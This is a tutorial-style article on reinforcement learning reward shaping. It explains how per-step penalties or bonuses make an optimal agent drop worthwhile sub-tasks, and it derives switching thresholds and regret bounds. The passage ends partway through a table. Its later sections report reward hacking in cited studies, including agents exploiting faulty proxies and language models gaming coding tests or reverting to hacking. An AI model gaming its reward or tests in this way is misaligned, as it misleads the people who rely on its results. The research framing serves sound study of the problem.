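# When Reward Shaping Makes a Worthwhile Sub-task Look Too Costly

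## What does it mean for an agent's optimal policy to be wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by collecting rewards. A reward is a number that follows each action, calculated by a rule that a designer writes. Training moves the agent towards the behaviour that earns the largest total reward. Changing the rule, for example by subtracting a little for every step to discourage delay, can therefore change which behaviour earns the most. A useful detour that loses some reward at first but gains more later can become a net loss under the new rule, and an agent that optimises perfectly will then skip it.

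An optimal policy is the best one available under a particular reward. The policy that collects the most training reward may do badly under a reward that reflects what the designer wanted, and in that sense an optimal policy can be wrong.

### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Murphy (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field. The process consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward function. At every step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters.

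A policy is a rule for choosing actions, state by state. The return is the sum of the rewards from now until the end, usually with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. For a task of known length, the designer can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards.

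The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return ("expected" because transitions may involve chance). Write V\*(s) for the expected return from state s when the agent acts optimally from there on. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

V\*(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · expected V\*(next state) ]

An agent does best from a state by choosing the action with the best combination of immediate reward and value of the next state. In a small problem, you can therefore find the optimal policy by hand, starting at the end and working backwards.

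Suppose an agent stands at an exit. It can finish now for a reward of 10, or it can first do a sub-task, which takes two steps away from the exit and two steps back, and then finish for a reward of 30. Each step has a true cost of 1, finishing has no cost, and γ is 1. The state has to record whether the agent has done the sub-task, since the reward at the exit depends on it. The longer path returns 30 − 4 = 26, compared with 10 for finishing now. The net gain of the sub-task, meaning what it adds to the true return after its true costs, is therefore 16, and the optimal policy is to do the sub-task before finishing.

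### Why designers add to the reward

Designers may change a reward that already expresses what they want because such rewards are often rare and late. Murphy points out that even a correct reward function can be hard to optimise when it is zero for almost every state and action, because the agent gets no feedback until it happens to reach the goal. In driving, for example, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that much of what makes a drive good or bad is settled only at its end. After minutes or hours, it is difficult to tell which of the driver's actions deserve the credit.

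So designers give the agent hints through reward shaping. They add a shaping reward F to the true reward R, and the agent trains on the sum.

R′ = R + F

*Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* describes shaping as "a positive or negative artificial increment to the native task rewards", so a penalty on every step and a bonus for progress are both shaping rewards.

The better-known failures come from bonuses. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known bugs of this sort to shaping rewards that lack a form they call potential-based. Toryn Klassen gave a numerical example in a 2016 lecture on the paper. A bicycle loses 1 per step and gains 100 at the goal. The designer adds 3 for each step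 in the right direction and nothing for steps in the wrong one. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each loop of one step forward and one back earns 1, and enough loops earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had reported similar behaviour in a simulator in 1998. They rewarded their bicycle agent for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

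A bonus can also make the next worthwhile move look like a bad choice. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the designer's reward function gives a little reward for an instrumental goal, a state that matters only as a way to reach something better. The terminal goal still gives far more reward. But after reaching it, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so the policy with the highest average reward is to stay at the instrumental goal.

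Penalties get less attention, though they are common enough. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and were confident that 13 of them shaped the reward, while another 2 arguably did. One of the 13 penalised changing lanes. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for calm driving, but it also discourages a car from moving over to give room to an unpredictable pedestrian. The lane change incurs a small penalty now, and its benefit comes later, if at all.

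### A penalty that removes the sub-task

The agent at the exit is another example. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 5 to each step to discourage wandering. Each step now reduces the training reward by 6. Finishing at once takes no steps and still earns 10, while the longer path takes four steps and earns 30 − 24 = 6. The agent is therefore right to finish at once, because that maximises the reward it is given.

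Working backwards through Bellman's equation gives the best obtainable return from each point on the path:

| Where the agent stands | True reward | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At the exit, sub-task not begun | 26 (by doing the sub-task) | 10 (by finishing now) |
| One step out | 27 | 12 |
| Two steps out, about to turn back | 28 | 18 |
| One step from the exit, on the way back | 29 | 24 |
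| At the exit, sub-task done | 30 | 30 |

Only the decision in the first row changes. An agent already one step out would carry on even under the penalty, since carrying on is worth 12 and going back to finish for 10 is worth 4. The agent can still do the sub-task and still takes the 30 at the end into account, but the penalty makes the first step not worth taking.

Two quantities describe what went wrong. The distortion is the total shaping reward the agent collects without the sub-task, minus the total it collects with it: here 0 − (−20) = 20. The shaped reward changes the apparent worth of the sub-task by exactly that amount:

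apparent gain = net gain − distortion = 16 − 20 = −4

The agent drops the sub-task when the distortion exceeds the net gain. If the shaping reward added up to the same total on both paths, the distortion would be zero and this choice would not change, however large the total was.

The other quantity is regret, the true return lost by following the policy that is optimal under the shaped reward. Here it is 26 − 10 = 16. (In much of reinforcement learning, "regret" means a loss that accumulates during learning, but here it compares two finished policies.) Skipping wins by 4 in training, and that margin measures how firmly the agent will hold to its choice, not how much true return it loses.

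A designer who watches only the training reward may not see any of this, because the agent reaches 10, the highest possible shaped return. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can seem to help because it speeds up learning, while it lowers the best performance the agent can reach without the designer noticing.

In the wider literature, such cases count as reward hacking, in which an agent does well by a proxy, or stand-in, for the true reward but poorly by the true reward itself. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a formal criterion from Skalse and colleagues (2022), who call a true reward and its proxy "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. Finishing now and doing the sub-task are such a pair, because they earn 10 and 26 under the true reward but 10 and 6 under the shaped one. The word "hacking" suggests an agent that exploits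 a loophole, which fits the circling bicycle better than an agent that skips a sub-task because the shaped reward penalizes it too heavily.

### Wrong objective or unfinished learning

An agent with a correct reward can also skip a worthwhile sub-task because it has not yet learned that the sub-task increases its total reward. Its behavior then looks the same as that of an agent that skips the sub-task because its reward is wrong.

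Even without the penalty, a beginner that is as likely to do something else as to carry on at each of the four steps completes the round trip without a slip only once in 16 attempts on average. With a sub-task of 20 steps, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until it receives the 30, all its experience favours the 10. Learners of a common type keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. Wiewiora (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that if these estimates start too low, the time such a learner needs to reach a goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

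An agent can also learn successfully but from the wrong objective. Wiewiora describes this case in the same note, in which the learner converges on a policy that is optimal with the shaping rewards but suboptimal for the original task. More training, better exploration or a larger network would help an agent that hasn't finished learning, but would only make the penalised agent more certain to skip the sub-task.

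Some reward errors make the optimal policy wrong, while others leave it correct but make it harder to learn. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies training that directly raises the probability of outputs with above-average reward. In one harmful error, a bad output gets a higher proxy reward than the best output, so maximising the proxy can lead to reward hacking. In another, a bad output starts out more probable than the best output and gets a proxy reward above the current average but below that of the best output. The optimal policy is still correct because the best output still has the highest reward, but training can stall around the bad output for a long time. A designer who sees an agent stuck on mediocre behaviour might blame the objective, even though a perfect optimiser would have had no difficulty with the same reward.

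Another possibility is goal misgeneralisation, in which the deployed agent pursues a goal that conflicts with the one its training objective encoded. Here too, the optimal policy under the training reward may have been good.

A wrong optimal policy, by contrast, depends only on the reward and the environment, not on the learning algorithm. To study it, we assume a perfect optimiser and work out what it would do. Knox and colleagues likewise assess reward functions independently of the algorithm that will optimise them. For the agent at the exit, working this out takes two sums. In a large problem, nobody can compute the optimal policy exactly, so it may be hard to tell which of these failures has occurred.

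### When skipping is not an error

Everything so far assumed that the penalty of 5 was artificial. Suppose instead that each step uses up another 5 units' worth of fuel, money or computing time, which the designer had forgotten to count. Then the true penalty for each step is 6, the sub-task truly returns 6, and the designer ought to want the agent to finish for 10. The training reward and the agent's behaviour are the same as before, but both are now right because the true reward has changed.

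*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines the true reward as expressing the designer's preferences over outcomes, whatever the actions that produced them. This definition allows a penalty for each step, provided the outcome includes what the agent used up along the way. Knox and colleagues list time spent, fuel consumption and vehicle wear among the things that contribute to the worth of a drive, alongside progress and collisions. They object to rewarding behaviour that is merely a heuristic for good driving, and they condense the standard textbook advice into the rule "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

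In practice a penalty is often part one and part the other. The table below keeps the training reward fixed, at 6 per step, and varies only how much of the penalty of 5 reflects a real cost:

| Real part of the penalty | True cost per step | Net gain of the sub-task | Distortion | Regret from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The agent skips in every row, and neither its behaviour nor its training reward shows which row it is in. The row depends on the designer's costs.

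Designers do not always know this fact themselves. Knox and colleagues concede that the boundary between true reward and shaping reward is not always clear when nobody has stated the true objective, as in driving. They suggest designing the reward in units of money, but I think this would help here only as far as someone can put a price on a minute or a near miss. They also warn against redundant attributes, which are two terms in a reward that measure the same outcome. If the original penalty of 1 per step already accounted for the agent's time, and the designer adds 5 more "because time matters", the concern is valid but the whole 5 is distortion.

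## How large must the added cost be before a worthwhile sub-task is dropped?

A penalty of 5 per step made the agent at the exit skip a sub-task worth 16, but a penalty of 3 would not have. The sub-task takes four extra steps, so a penalty of p per step gives a distortion of 4p and an apparent gain of 16 − 4p. If p is below 4, the apparent gain is positive and the agent still does the sub-task. If p is exactly 4, both paths earn 10 in training and the agent has no reason to prefer either. If p is above 4, the agent earns more in training by finishing at once.

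The same subtraction works for any optional sub-task. If the net gain is g and the sub-task takes n extra steps, the distortion is np, and the agent drops the sub-task when np exceeds g, that is, when

p > g / n

So the switching point is the net gain per extra step. For other shaping rewards, suppose the designer multiplies F by a weight w, and let D be the distortion when w = 1. The agent drops the sub-task when wD exceeds g, so no positive weight will make the agent drop it if D is zero or negative. A bonus that the agent misses while doing the sub-task adds to D just as a penalty does.

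In the example, the regret is 0 for any penalty below 4 and 16 for any penalty above 4. A small increase near the threshold, from 3.9 to 4.1, therefore raises the regret from 0 to 16. A penalty of 400 does no more harm than one of 4.1, because the agent already finishes at once and takes no penalised steps, so raising the penalty further cannot change what it does.

As the penalty per step rises, the agent first drops the sub-tasks with the lowest net gain per step, even if their total net gain is large. A 40-step sub-task with a net gain of 80 has a switching point of 2, while a one-step sub-task with a net gain of 3 has a switching point of 3. At a penalty of 2.5 per step, the agent drops the 40-step sub-task and keeps the one-step sub-task.

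### Several sub-tasks

Most environments offer more than one sub-task. Suppose the agent at the exit can do any of three sub-tasks, which each take four extra steps and have net gains of 2, 6 and 16. Each begins and ends at the exit and adds the same amount to the final reward whether or not the agent does the others. Finishing at once is still worth 10, so doing all three is worth 34. Dividing each net gain by the four extra steps gives switching points of 0.5, 1.5 and 4.

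| Penalty per step | Sub-tasks the agent still does | Extra steps | True return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All three | 12 | 34 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Those worth 6 and 16 | 8 | 32 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 4 | The one worth 16 | 4 | 26 | 8 |
| Above 4 | None | 0 | 10 | 24 |

The single jump is now a series of small steps. With 100 sub-tasks whose switching points are evenly spaced between 0 and 10, each increase of 0.1 in the penalty would cause about one more sub-task to be dropped, and a plot of the average true return would look like a smooth slope. A reader could easily conclude that raising the penalty slightly always lowers performance slightly, when each sub-task is either unaffected or dropped entirely.

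The best shaped return falls without jumps as the penalty rises. With the three sub-tasks, it is 34 with no penalty, 28 at a penalty of 0.5, 20 at 1.5 and 10 at 4, with straight lines between those points. The old and new policies earn the same shaped return at a switching point, so the switch appears only as a change of slope.

Adding up switching points like this fails when sub-tasks share steps, so the safe approach is to compare whole policies. For example, suppose two items lie at the far end of the same four-step round trip, and each adds 7 to the final reward. Together they have a net gain of 14 − 4 = 10 and a switching point of 2.5. Alone, each has a net gain of 3 and a switching point of 0.75. A designer who checked the items one at a time would predict that a penalty of 1 removes both, but the agent keeps both until the penalty reaches 2.5 and then drops both.

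### When the sub-task may fail

Now suppose the sub-task succeeds half the time instead of always. The agent receives a final reward of 30 after a success and 10 after a failure, and walks the four steps either way. The expected final reward is 20 and the true cost of the steps is 4, so the net gain from doing the sub-task falls from 16 to 6. The switching point is now 6/4 = 1.5.

With a success probability of q, the net gain is 20q − 4 and the switching point is 5q − 1. Halving the chance of success more than halves the switching point, because the steps reduce the gain by 4 whether or not the agent succeeds. At q = 0.25, a penalty of just over 0.25 per step makes the agent skip a sub-task that is still worth doing.

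The agent drops the sub-task at the same penalty even if it can retry until it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds half the time, it needs two attempts on average, or eight steps, so the net gain is 20 − 8 = 12. This is still 1.5 per step, but the agent now loses 12 instead of 6 by giving up.

### Why a larger weight never helps the optimal policy

The staircase went down at every step, and this holds in general. The proof uses only the fact that the value of any fixed policy is linear in the weight on F.

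A fixed policy takes the same actions whatever the rewards are, so it produces the same paths with the same probabilities. On each path, the shaped return is the true return plus w times the total of F. Averaging over the paths gives

J_w(π) = J_R(π) + w · J_F(π)

where J_R(π) is the expected true return of policy π and J_F(π) is the expected total of F. Discounting does not affect the argument, provided both totals use the same discount factor. As w changes, each policy traces a straight line with slope J_F(π). For a penalty on each step, F is −1 per step, w is p, and the slope is minus the expected number of steps. In the original example the lines are 10, for finishing at once, and 26 − 4p, for doing the sub-task first. They cross at p = 4.

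The optimal policy at a given weight is the one whose line is highest there. The best shaped return therefore follows the upper edge of the lines, a convex curve made of straight pieces. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for any number of rewards with separate weights. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats a related problem as a linear programme with one changing parameter, and calls the parameter values at which the optimal policy changes "critical points".

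Now take two weights, v and w, with 0 ≤ v < w. Let π_v be optimal at v and π_w optimal at w. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

J_R(π_v) + v · J_F(π_v) ≥ J_R(π_w) + v · J_F(π_w)

J_R(π_w) + w · J_F(π_w) ≥ J_R(π_v) + w · J_F(π_v)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the true returns leaves

(w − v) · [J_F(π_w) − J_F(π_v)] ≥ 0

Since w − v is positive, π_w collects at least as much shaping reward as π_v. With a penalty on steps, this means that it takes no more steps on average. Rearranging the inequality for weight v then gives

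J_R(π_v) − J_R(π_w) ≥ v · [J_F(π_w) − J_F(π_v)] ≥ 0

So the policy that is optimal at the larger weight cannot have the higher true return.

*Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves the matching result for an agent that minimises one cost plus λ times a second cost. As λ rises, the second cost falls or stays the same, the first rises or stays the same, and both change in steps.

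The result applies only to scaling a single F up or down. Adding another reward term can prevent the sub-task from being dropped. For example, a bonus of 20 for completing it would exactly offset a penalty of 5 on each of its four steps. The proof assumes a perfect optimiser, whereas a real learner may reach a better policy with a larger weight if the hints help it find the goal at all. The result also holds only if R already counts every real cost.

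### A grid world with published thresholds

Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives a standard illustration in the chapter *Making Complex Decisions*. An agent moves on a grid four squares wide and three high, starting at the bottom left. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Every non-exit square has the same step reward, normally −0.04, and there is no discounting.

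The chapter gives the optimal policy for several ranges of the step reward:

| Step reward | What the optimal policy does |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits for ever |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk of falling into the −1 exit, even if it must walk into a wall many times |
| −0.04 | Mostly plays safe, but accepts a small risk in two squares |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and accepts the risk of the −1 exit |
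| Below −1.6284 | Generally heads for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |

According to the chapter, six other policies are optimal in other ranges. *Exercise 17.7*, which accompanies the textbook, is to find every threshold, with a hint to first prove the linearity used above. The agent's choice has the same form as deciding whether to do a sub-task, even though there is no separate sub-task here, because reaching the better exit, or reaching it safely, takes extra steps that are penalized.

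In the third square of the bottom row, the agent has a close choice between going up, past the −1 exit, and taking the longer route left. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, calculates the expected value of the next square for each move at a step reward of −0.04. Going left is worth 0.651 and going up 0.632, so the agent goes left. Solving Bellman's equations for this square shows that the agent switches to going up at a step reward of about −0.045, so an added penalty of 0.005 per step is enough to change the policy. The loss is also small, about 0.02 for an agent in that square. An agent that starts at the bottom left and follows the original policy never reaches the square, so it loses nothing from this change.

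The word "generally" is in the last row of the table because of an exception. Gao points out that in the square just left of the −1 exit, the agent still tries for the +1 exit when the step reward is below −1.6284, because this is better on average. Trying for the +1 exit from that square takes 2.33 steps on average and ends with an average exit reward of 0.75, since the agent sometimes slips into the wrong exit. Heading for the −1 exit takes an average of 1.38 steps and ends with an average exit reward of −0.82. Trying for the +1 exit therefore gains 1.57 in exit reward for 0.95 extra steps, or about 1.65 per extra step. By the straight-line formula, the agent takes the −1 exit from this square too once the step reward falls below about −1.65, so the exception covers only the narrow range between about −1.65 and −1.6284.

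If the true step reward is −0.04 and the designer adds a penalty that brings the total to −2 per step, the agent at the start heads along the bottom row towards the −1 exit. Under the true reward, its policy returns about −0.98, compared with 0.705 for the policy that is optimal at −0.04, so the regret is about 1.69.

A bonus can do more harm than an added cost. Adding 0.05 to each step raises the step reward from −0.04 to +0.01, so the agent earns more the longer it stays. Without discounting, its shaped return grows without limit, while its true return falls by 0.04 at each step. Gao notes that the agent can move in any direction in most squares and has to take care only in the three squares next to the exits. In *MDP*, a set of code examples for the same grid, Hahsler simulated a randomly chosen policy that never reached an exit. Each of the 1,000 runs had a return of −4 when it was cut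 off at 100 steps, and would have kept losing at the same rate if it had continued.

Published values for this grid can differ because some people leave out the step penalty for the move into an exit. Hahsler leaves it out and gets 0.745 from the start, while the textbook chapter gives 0.705. Every path that ends makes exactly one such move, so leaving out its penalty raises the value of every policy that eventually exits by the same 0.04 and does not change the thresholds between those policies.

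### The same grid without chance

If every move goes where the agent intends, the agent can reach the +1 exit in five moves from the start and the −1 exit in four. With a step reward of r, the two routes return 5r + 1 and 4r − 1, which are equal at r = −2. When r is below −2, saving one step is worth more than the difference of 2 between the exits, so the agent goes to the −1 exit.

At the true step reward of −0.04, the route to the +1 exit returns 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and the route to the −1 exit returns −1 − 0.16 = −1.16, so the regret from choosing the −1 exit is 1.96. The switch to that exit also happens at an added penalty of 1.96 per step, because the better exit takes one extra step and the net gain per extra step is therefore the whole net gain.

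The switching point still depends on where the agent starts. The bottom right corner is one move from the −1 exit and four moves from the +1 exit. An agent that starts there saves three steps by taking the −1 exit, and it switches to that exit at a step reward of −2/3.

From the start, the agent takes a shortest route to the +1 exit for any step reward between −2 and 0. The original grid has many thresholds because the agent can slip. It must therefore decide, for example, whether to take a slightly longer route to slightly reduce its chance of falling into the wrong exit, and each such decision has its own threshold.

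### Do more capable agents switch abruptly?

The calculations above assume a perfect agent and vary the reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead trained agents of varying capability on faulty rewards. They varied capability by changing the network's size, the length of training, how finely the agent could choose its actions and how much noise was in its observations. They used nine faulty rewards across four environments: traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose management and an Atari game.

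More capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward but less of the true reward. This happened for five of the nine faulty rewards, and in four of those five the true reward fell abruptly, with a visible change in behaviour. In one traffic task, the true reward depended on commuting time but the proxy rewarded average speed. Larger networks learned to hold back the cars waiting to merge, so the cars already on the motorway could drive fast while the others stood still.

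These jumps resemble the ones in the staircase, but the cause is different. Greater capability adds to the set of policies an agent can find and carry out. The best proxy return in the larger set can't be lower, but the true return can drop suddenly when a newly available policy has the highest proxy return. Blocking a motorway entrance at the right moments takes some skill, but even a weak agent can usually skip a sub-task, so there is less reason to expect skipping to appear suddenly as agents improve.

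Harder optimisation can also lower the true return when the set of policies stays fixed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains this geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a convex solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. Moving in the proxy's direction may raise the true return at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the true return may then fall while the proxy return keeps rising.

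Later work on language models has not settled whether more capability brings more reward hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold in model size for hacking in its coding environment. Hacking became visible only in models that, when probed directly, also showed a measurable tendency to model the proxy evaluator and how to exploit it. The effect appeared in more than one model family. Safety behaviour could partly suppress hacking even in models where this tendency was strong, so size alone did not determine how much a model hacked.

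Two benchmarks for coding agents suggest the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' performance on visible and hidden tests. Weaker and stronger models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps. Even the strongest models had a gap. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that the rate of reward hacking fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, but found no significant trend over time across models. It also found far more hacking on ambiguous problems than on unambiguous ones, though it had only 9 ambiguous problems and 145 unambiguous ones.

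These findings are compatible. Pan and colleagues trained each agent on the faulty reward, whereas the two benchmarks tested existing models. A more capable model may be better both at exploiting a faulty test and at solving the problem honestly, in which case it would have less to gain from the exploit.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives some evidence that this balance matters during training. Its models went through a period of solving problems legitimately and could then go back to hacking. To find out why, the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, with limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the shorter the legitimate period before the models returned to hacking. This resembles the switching condition, where the useful behaviour is dropped when it yields too little compared with the alternative. But the experiment is only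 an analogy, because the limit changed what the models learned from at each update, not which policy was optimal. When the researchers tried easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct continued to solve them legitimately, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which found fewer correct solutions, went back to hacking.

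## How bad can the error be in the worst case?

The switching points so far came from comparing particular policies in small problems. A large problem has too many policies to list, so a designer would like a limit on the regret that holds in any environment. Such a limit exists and has a short proof.

Write π\* for the policy that is optimal under the true reward R, and π′ for the policy that is optimal under the shaped reward R + F. Since π′ is the best policy under the shaped reward, it earns at least as much of that reward as π\* does:

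J_R(π′) + J_F(π′) ≥ J_R(π\*) + J_F(π\*)

Rearranging gives

J_R(π\*) − J_R(π′) ≤ J_F(π′) − J_F(π\*)

The left side is the regret, so the regret is at most the shaping reward that the chosen policy collects minus the shaping reward that the truly optimal policy would have collected. The argument assumes nothing about the environment except that the totals are finite.

For the agent at the exit, with a penalty of 5 per step, the chosen policy collects 0 in shaping reward and the truly optimal one collects −20. The limit is therefore 20, while the regret is 16. The difference of 4 is the margin by which skipping the sub-task wins in training. The regret always equals the limit minus this margin, so the limit is nearly exact when the agent only just prefers the wrong policy and loose when it prefers that policy strongly. For example, raising the penalty from 4.1 to 400 raises the limit from 16.4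 to 1,600, but the regret stays at 16.

### When no single reward is far wrong

The inequality requires knowledge of both policies. A cruder limit requires only the size of the largest error. Suppose that F never exceeds ε in either direction at any step. Then the most shaping reward that any policy can collect is

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

and the least is −ε/(1 − γ). The difference between two policies cannot be more than the distance between these extremes, so

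regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1, the limit is 2 at γ = 0.9, 20 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.999. If F is only a penalty, between −ε and 0, the limit halves because the range of F is half as wide. In an undiscounted task that lasts at most H steps, H replaces 1/(1 − γ) in the limit.

A designer who wrote the shaping reward can read ε from the code, but ε is unknown for a reward learned from human judgements, because nobody has the true reward to compare it with.

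The limit can't be lowered without further assumptions, as a small example shows. An agent chooses once between two states, A and B, and stays in the chosen state forever. A's true reward is 0.19 at every step, starting with the first, and B's is 0. The designer's shaping reward subtracts 0.1 from A and adds 0.1 to B, so the rewards in training are 0.09 for A and 0.10 for B. The agent therefore chooses B and loses 0.19 of true reward at every step. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted loss is 19, compared with the limit of 20. Raising A's true reward towards 0.2 brings the loss arbitrarily close to 20. At exactly 0.2, the two states tie in training, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of B loses the full 20.

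The example also shows where the factor of 2 comes from. The error makes the better state look worse by ε and the worse state look better by ε, so it can hide a true difference of up to 2ε per step.

### Where the bound comes from

Many learning methods estimate the value of each state, and in large problems they have to approximate these values instead of storing a separate entry for every state. A small error in the approximation cannot make the agent perform arbitrarily badly. Bertsekas showed this in 1987, and *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) tightened his result slightly. If every estimated value is within ε of the true optimal value, and the agent always takes the action that looks best according to the estimates, it loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

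Their proof starts from the state where the agent's loss, L, is largest. There the agent takes some action b instead of the best action a because b looks at least as good. For each action, the estimated value of the next state can be off by up to ε and is discounted by γ, so b is worse than a by at most 2γε. The agent then loses at most L from the next state onward, since L is the largest loss in any state. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ). The total loss can be larger than the loss from one mistake because the agent can make a similar mistake at every later step.

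A corollary also allows the immediate rewards to be wrong by up to α, which raises the limit to (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ). This equals the shaping limit, 2α/(1 − γ), when ε is 0, meaning that the agent values the future correctly and misjudges only the next reward. An agent trained on a shaped reward misjudges the future as well, and its values can be off by as much as α/(1 − γ). Substituting this for ε gives 2α/(1 − γ)², which is 2,000 instead of 20 when α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The first inequality avoids this overestimate by comparing whole policies.

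The whole-policy argument is closer to the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The lemma compares one fixed policy's value in two slightly different decision processes, such as a real environment and a learned model of it. Jamieson's lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning give a modern version in which the rewards are the same and the transition probabilities differ. Reward shaping is the opposite case, and a simpler one. The transitions are the same and the rewards differ by at most ε, so any fixed policy's two returns are within ε/(1 − γ) of each other. Applying this bound once to π\* and once to π′ gives the factor of 2.

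Kearns and Singh also give a precise meaning to the factor 1/(1 − γ), which they call the horizon time. Over roughly that many steps, the discounted return of any policy approaches its full value. To come within a tolerance t, when no reward exceeds R_max, it is enough to count

(1/(1 − γ)) · log(R_max / (t(1 − γ)))

steps. For γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 920 steps. Discounting shrinks the later errors, but an agent with this discount factor still has hundreds of steps in which they add up.

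A policy with small regret can still behave badly. Singh and Yee warn that with strong discounting, a policy that never reaches the goal may be worth almost as much as one that goes straight there. For example, if γ = 0.9 and a goal worth 1 is 50 steps away, its value at the start is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A bonus of 0.001 for each step spent at the start adds up to 0.01 after discounting, so the agent stays there. Its regret is only about 0.005, even though it never reaches the goal.

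### Why repetition makes small errors serious

The effect of an error depends on how often the agent meets it. Let N_π(s, a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The total shaping reward is then the sum of F(s, a) · N_π(s, a) over all states and actions, and the first inequality becomes

regret ≤ sum over s and a of F(s, a) · [N_π′(s, a) − N_π\*(s, a)]

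An error's contribution to the sum is proportional to its size and to the difference in how often the two policies visit the state where it occurs. If both visit that state equally often, the error cancels. An error of 0.1 contributes at most 0.1 if the agent can collect it only once, but up to 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99, if the agent can collect it at every step.

True rewards may repeat too, so that alone doesn't make long horizons dangerous. When every true reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The corresponding limits for ε = 0.1 are 2 and 20, a fifth of the largest return in both cases. Long horizons become dangerous when the error repeats but the true reward doesn't. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 100 now, which ends the task, or stay where it is for a bonus of b per step. It stays if b/(1 − γ) exceeds 100. This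 takes a bonus of just over 1 at γ = 0.99, and just over 0.1 at γ = 0.999, which is about a thousandth of the reward it gives up.

The classic case is the circling bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). A bicycle riding in a circle approaches the goal for part of each lap and moves away for the rest. The agent got a bonus for approaching but no penalty for moving away, so it earned some reward on every lap without having to reach the goal.

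Klassen's numerical version, from the lecture on Ng and colleagues, is simple enough to check against the inequality. Put the bicycle in the last square before the goal. It can finish for 100, or it can keep riding one step back for −1 and one step forward for 2, which includes the bonus of 3. Without discounting, there is never a reason to finish. With discounting, the answer depends on γ:

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
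|---|---|---|
| Shaped return from finishing now | 100 | 100 |
| Shaped return from looping for ever | 49 | 499 |
| True return from looping for ever | −100 | −1,000 |
| Optimal choice under the shaped reward | Finish | Loop |
| Regret | 0 | 1,100 |

The bonus becomes harmful at a γ of about 0.995. The bonus and the largest error in any single reward both stay at 3, but lengthening the horizon makes the agent lose eleven times the value of the goal, because it misses the goal's reward of 100 and is also penalized for every step of riding back and forth.

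At γ = 0.999, the looping policy collects about 1,499 in bonuses and the finishing policy collects none, so the first inequality limits the regret to 1,499. Subtracting the training margin of 399 gives the actual regret of 1,100. The cruder formula, with bonuses between 0 and 3, gives a limit of 3,000 because it leaves out the steps the agent must spend riding back between bonuses.

### A small reward for a means

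In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy build an example in which the agent ends up with the worst available policy. The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". Here δ is a small probability (ε in the paper).

| State | True reward | Next state after "move" | Next state after "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Instrumental goal with probability δ, otherwise the common state | Common state |
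| Instrumental goal | −1 | Terminal goal | Instrumental goal |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | Common state | Common state |

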